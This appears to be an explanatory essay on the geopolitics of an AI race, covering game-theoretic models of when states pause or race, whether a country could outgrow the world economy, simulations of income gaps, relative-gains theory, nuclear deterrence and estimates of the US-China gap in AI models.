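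A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^((1−s)/σ), or about 2.1 with these numbers. Suppose a laggard expects the leader to pause. The laggard wins 27% of the time if it also pauses and 44% of the time if it races, but 15% of its wins from racing end in catastrophe. If the loser gets nothing, the laggard's average payoff is 0.27 from pausing and 0.44 × (0.85 − 0.15C) from racing, where C is how bad losing control would be relative to how good a safe win would be. The laggard therefore pauses only if it thinks C is at least about 1.57.

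The general formula for this threshold is

C = W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−(1−s)/σ)) × P − 1.

If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the threshold falls from 1.57 to 0.80. The laggard's chances of winning are still 27% and 44%, but losing would be less bad for it, so a smaller danger is enough to make it pause. The table below applies the same reasoning to both states.

| What the two states do | Range of C if the loser gets nothing (W = 1) | Range of C if the loser gets 0.3 (W = 0.7) |
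|---|---|---|
| Both race | Below 0.70 | Below 0.19 |
| The leader pauses and the laggard races | 0.70 to 1.57 | 0.19 to 0.80 |
| Both pause | Above 1.57 | Above 0.80 |

If the two states are level, each one's best choice can depend on what it expects the other to do. With W = 1 and σ = 0.2, this happens when C is between about 0.76 and 2.16. In that range, both states pause if they trust each other and race if they don't.

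Confidence about the technology makes pausing harder. If σ is 0.1 instead of 0.2, the laggard's threshold rises from 1.57 to 3.56, because racing then triples its chance of winning, from 12% to 38%.

A pause in this model only delays the outcome, since one of the states eventually wins. The competition ends as soon as one does, though Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a real loser might carry on and build its own superintelligence. If it could do so a few months later, W might be small even if the leader was almost certain to come first.

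### Whether the race has a finish line

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that a race needs a finish line, and that countries don't race to a particular GDP in the same sense. People who want their country to race usually assume that control of artificial general intelligence (AGI) would bring a decisive strategic advantage. Without that advantage, the loser could join with other countries to resist the winner and might eventually catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers, and argue that racing isn't in a state's interest even if it could.

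The case for racing can be modeled as a game between two states in which only the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact size. *The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, orders the payoffs differently.

| | Payoffs in the case for racing | Payoffs in *The Manhattan Trap* |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 10 each |
| Only one races | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 for the racer, 0 for the other |
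| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

The first set of payoffs creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. With the second set, racing is better only if the rival races too. If we take the numbers literally, a state should hold back when it thinks the chance of its rival holding back is greater than one in nine.

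Katzke and Futerman give racing alone a low payoff because they think it could provoke a war, produce a system that nobody controls or destroy democracy in the winning country. But they also show why a frightened state might accept these risks. Suppose a government believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that holding back carries a 20% risk that its rival will go ahead, which it considers as bad as losing control. It will then build the system unless it can check that the rival is holding back too.

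Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Both economies would grow fastest if the countries cooperated, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. Self-interested governments therefore do not reach the outcome with the largest absolute payoff.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

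A country might also become dominant without winning any contest. Tom Davidson explores this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he calls speculative. A country that produced more than 99% of the world's output could have a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking international norms.

This can't happen if every economy grows exponentially at the same rate, because each country's share then stays fixed. But AGI could make growth speed up. An economy whose workers are machines can turn its output into more workers, who produce more output. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

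Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t),

where Y0 is a country's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times the country's current output, so a larger economy grows faster. The equation is easier to use upside down, as 1/Y(t) = 1/Y0 − kt. Every country's value of 1/Y falls by the same amount each year, so the difference between two countries' values never changes.

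If the leader starts with 60 units of output and the follower with 40, the reciprocals of their outputs are 1/60 and 1/40. When the leader's output has grown tenfold, to 600 units, its reciprocal has fallen by about 0.015. The follower's reciprocal has fallen by the same amount, from 0.025 to 0.010, so the follower now produces 100 units.

| Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share | Leader's share if both grow exponentially at the same rate |
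|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 60% | 60% |
| 600 | 100 | 86% | 60% |
| 6,000 | 118 | 98% | 60% |
| 60,000 | 120 | 99.8% | 60% |

The follower never gets poorer. Its output triples while its share falls from 40% to almost nothing.

If the leader's economy starts by growing 3% a year, the first tenfold increase takes 30 years and the next takes three. Four months after that, output in the equation becomes infinite, so the equation can describe only part of any real economy's growth. Davidson thinks that at the limits of technology, output might double in a few weeks. He also notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

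### What trade and copying do to a lead

The equation assumes that each country grows on its own. If countries trade freely, their growth depends on the output of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about 25% of the world's output. If the other countries formed a bloc and shut it out, the equation implies that the American share would fall to about 4.5% by the time the bloc had grown tenfold.

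A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that level if it leads in AI. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

Even a country with most of the world's output would need things that others make, such as the Dutch company ASML's machines for making advanced chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output by two-thirds. The leader's share of world output would stay the same, and if its output doubled every year, the leader could recover the loss in about 19 months. It might not have to stop trading, since a credible threat to do so could get it better terms.

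Davidson finds technological diffusion, the spread of new technology to people who did not invent it, a much stronger objection. Copying something usually takes less work than inventing it, which helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States for decades. AI companies also reveal useful information. When OpenAI announced o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, it published a graph showing that the model did better with more computing time. According to Davidson, the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. Customers can also train their own models on the answers of a model they pay to use, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to learn how it works.

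The leader would also have strong reasons to share its technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI would often be most valuable abroad. In Davidson's example, German workers use its advice to build robots with German machines. American companies compete to sell this advice, so much of the profit stays in Germany. The robots then build more robots there, and the new industry is spread around the world from the start.

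A government could ban sales of AI abroad, but this would make its own country poorer. Suppose the leading country produces 60 units of output and all other countries together produce 40. Selling AI abroad would raise the leader's output to 66 and the others' to 60. The leader would be 10% richer, but its share of total output would fall from 60% to 52%. Whether its government should allow the sales therefore depends on whether it wants to maximize the country's output or its share.

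Davidson doubts that the United States would make the second choice as things stand, because its companies want the revenue and many of its citizens would object to impoverishing other democracies. He thinks a small group that had seized power might make it, and so might an alliance of democracies that wanted to outgrow authoritarian states and already restricted exports of AI chips. An alliance would risk setting a precedent. If 51 of 100 equal members of the world economy outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. A single country faces less of this risk because its government can stop regions from breaking away.

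An economic lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources that nobody owns yet, such as the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the earth. A country might have 90% of world output only because it is temporarily ahead in technology. Others would catch up once it reached the limits of technology, but if it had taken 90% of the solar system's energy by then, it could keep its share. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of these resources.

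Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world, and thinks it unlikely but surprisingly plausible. The company would have to build up more physical capital than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion, while it was still the only one with the best AI. Starting from $1 trillion, it would need nine doublings to reach $512 trillion. If its machines could copy themselves every month, a nine-month lead would be enough. If each doubling took a year, which was his original estimate for the period just after AGI, the lead would have to last nine years. He now thinks faster doubling is more plausible, because AI might already be well beyond human level when the company starts to build.

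### A hundredfold gap in income

Sytsma's simulations combine several ways in which a lead can grow or fade. He tracks the gap between a leader and a follower in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it and in how much hardware they have. Copying and imitation tend to close these gaps, but each gap can also widen the others. For example, using AI widely produces experience that improves it, and better AI gets more use. Let β be the strength of the first effect and ρ the strength of the second. If the gap in quality would close at rate a by itself and the gap in use at rate b, the lead grows when

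βρ > ab.

When a and b are both 0.2 a year, ab is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.9, their product is 0.81, which is above ab, and even a small lead keeps growing. If they are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is below ab, and the lead fades. A leader can also pull away by spending its extra income on chips and data centres, or by using its AI to speed up its own AI research.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, drawing most of the model's parameters at random from wide ranges. He counted how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. If the two start level, this requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster for the whole period. The results depend on how long the leader's head start lasts and how quickly investment responds to higher productivity.

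| Length of head start | Runs reaching a 100-fold gap with fast investment | Runs reaching a 100-fold gap with slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

Sytsma summarizes this as a range of 40 to 60%. In about 21% of the runs, the forces that close the gap prevailed. In the remaining 28%, the gap was still growing, but the leader's income was only about 30% higher on average after 20 years.

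These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities that a country will achieve such dominance. One parameter determines whether a lead in AI quality shrinks or grows by itself. He drew it evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so about 62.5% of the runs assumed that a lead would grow. Roughly 78% of those runs reached the 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the others. Someone who thought such growth unlikely could get a much lower total from the same model.

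The follower's chance of preventing the gap also depends on its cause. Sytsma tested a follower that waits until the leader's income is five times its own, then tries to slow the leader's research and restrict its hardware. The most forceful intervention prevented the 100-fold gap in 93% of the cases without self-reinforcing AI progress, but in only 12% of the cases with it. Acting earlier usually helped more than acting more forcefully.

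Sytsma stresses that he models income rather than military power and leaves out alliances and other countries. A very large income gap doesn't always let one country dominate another. The American economy is on the order of a thousand times as large as North Korea's, but the United States has not been able to make North Korea disarm. North Korea has nuclear weapons, artillery within range of Seoul and a powerful neighbour in China.

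### When another country's gains are a threat

Whether a country should care about its share of world output was the subject of a long dispute among political scientists. Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that states often reject deals that would benefit them because they fear their partner will gain more and use the difference against them later. He proposed that a state judges a deal by

a − k(b − a),

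where a is its own gain, b is its partner's gain and k is how much the state minds being left behind. A deal that brings it 5 and its partner 10 scores 5 − 5k, so it refuses if k is above 1. Grieco expected k to be higher towards an old enemy than towards an ally.

Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that this concern matters much less when there are many states. If two states with 10 units each make a deal that gives one of them 1 unit and the other 2, the first state's share of their total falls from 50% to 48%. But if there are also eight other states with 10 units each that take no part in the deal, the first state's share of the total rises from 10% to 10.7%, so refusing the deal would leave it with fewer units and a smaller share. His argument is less reassuring about AI if the United States and China are so far ahead of everyone else that each compares itself only with the other.

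Robert Powell, in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), assumed that states care only about their own absolute payoff. In his model, they worry about relative gains only when a rival could profitably turn its larger gain into military force.

In a hypothetical example, two states with 100 units of wealth each consider a deal that would raise one to 110 and the other to 130. The richer state would then have a 70% chance of winning a war in which the victor takes everything that is left. If war destroys 10% of their combined wealth, attacking is worth 0.7 × 216, or about 151 units, to the richer state, which is more than the 130 it would have in peace. The poorer state could then expect only about 65 units, so it should refuse the deal. If war would destroy half their wealth, attacking is worth only 84 units to the richer state, so it stays at peace. The poorer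 state can then safely accept the deal and keep its 110. The richer state gains from attacking only if war would destroy less than about 23% of their combined wealth.

The two versions differ only in how much a country loses by using force. The deal, the gap it creates and the chance of winning a war are the same. Applied to AI, Powell's condition means that a country whose rival becomes ten times richer has good reason to worry if AI also lets countries attack without losing much, but can concentrate on its own gains if attacking remains ruinous for the attacker.

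### Nuclear retaliation and gradual leads

Nuclear weapons are the main reason war between great powers would be so destructive. Katzke and Futerman consider undermining a rival's ability to retaliate necessary for a decisive military advantage. This is very hard because a few surviving missiles can destroy several cities. If a country faced 100 missiles and had an independent 99% chance of stopping each one, there would still be a 63% chance that at least one got through. To reduce that to 1%, it would need a 99.99% chance of stopping each missile.

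Katzke and Futerman also think the leap in capability would have to be very fast. If AI improved gradually, other states would have time to see where the race was heading and attack the leader's data centres or steal its research. The technology would also spread, and a country doesn't need to be at the frontier to benefit from it. In their view, good security would not solve the leader's problem, because rivals who can't keep up by spying on the project have more reason to attack it.

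Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a gradual takeoff could still give one country a decisive strategic advantage. At some points in the past, a country with a 30-year technological lead would plausibly have had such an advantage. If AI makes technology advance ten times as fast, a country could build that lead in three years, and if it advances a hundred times as fast, in less than four months. Organisations can sometimes keep secrets for that long. Kokotajlo later found that this argument had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time, but the correction doesn't change its central point that a few months can matter much more when everything moves faster.

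Critics of the argument answered that a project can't hoard its technology for long. If AI is making the whole economy boom, projects that sell their inventions will earn far more than one that keeps them secret, and can spend the money on computers. This is a serious problem for a company that depends on investors. But Kokotajlo pointed out that a government can let its companies sell AI to everyone, tax them and spend the revenue on a secret project of its own.

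A secret project could keep its methods from spreading, which answers one of Katzke and Futerman's objections but not the other, since rivals may notice huge data centres even if they can't copy what runs inside them. It is also unclear whether 30 years of progress would be enough to stop nearly every missile. The American atomic monopoly ended after four years, before either side had an arsenal large enough to test this.

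### How far ahead American models are

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites figures from Stanford University's AI Index that show a shrinking American lead. The best American model was 9.3% ahead of the best Chinese one in January 2024 and 1.7% ahead in February 2025. The percentages compare ratings from a website where people choose between two models' answers. These ratings work much like Elo ratings in chess. At ratings near 1,400, a 1.7% lead is about 24 points, so people would prefer the American model's answer about 53% of the time.

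Gaps on standard tests shrank too. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024, the American lead fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and from 24.3 points to 1.6 on a set of mathematics problems. Part of this is saturation, since two models that both answer most questions correctly must have similar scores. But the lead also shrank on the ratings, which have no maximum score. China narrowed the gap with about a tenth of the American computing infrastructure and $9.3 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with $109 billion in the United States.

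Measuring a lead in time avoids the problem of saturated tests. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. That average may not match the lead at any particular moment, and it leaves out unreleased models.

For a seven-month lead to be worth the 30 years of ordinary progress in Kokotajlo's argument, technology would have to advance about 50 times as fast as it does today, and the lead would have to stay at seven months throughout. But if AI sped up the follower's research as much as the leader's, the follower might need only a few days to do what once took it seven months.

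A lead can also protect a country whose rival breaks an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models agreements to restrain AI. In the model, a follower has to erase the leader's advantage before it can get ahead, which gives the leader time to respond. A follower that does most of its own research closes the gap faster than one that relies on copying.

Spending more on computers may not preserve a leader's advantage. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that returns to computing power diminish so strongly that developers with small budgets will eventually build models nearly as good as the best. Suppose a model's error rate starts at 100% and halves with every tenfold increase in computing power. A leader with a million units of computing power then has an error rate of 1.6%, and a follower with a thousand units has 12.5%. Later the leader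 has a trillion units and the follower has a million. The leader's advantage in computing power has grown from a thousandfold to a millionfold, but the gap in error rates has shrunk from 11 percentage points to 1.5.

Whether that means the follower has caught up depends on what people use the models for. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) makes this point about expensive and cheap models, where the gap can widen or shrink depending on how we value different levels of capability. If the follower's model makes a mistake in 1% of steps and the leader's in 0.1%, their success rates per step differ by less than one percentage point. But on the earlier hundred-stage task, which any error ruins, the follower's model would finish 37% of the time and the leader's 90%.
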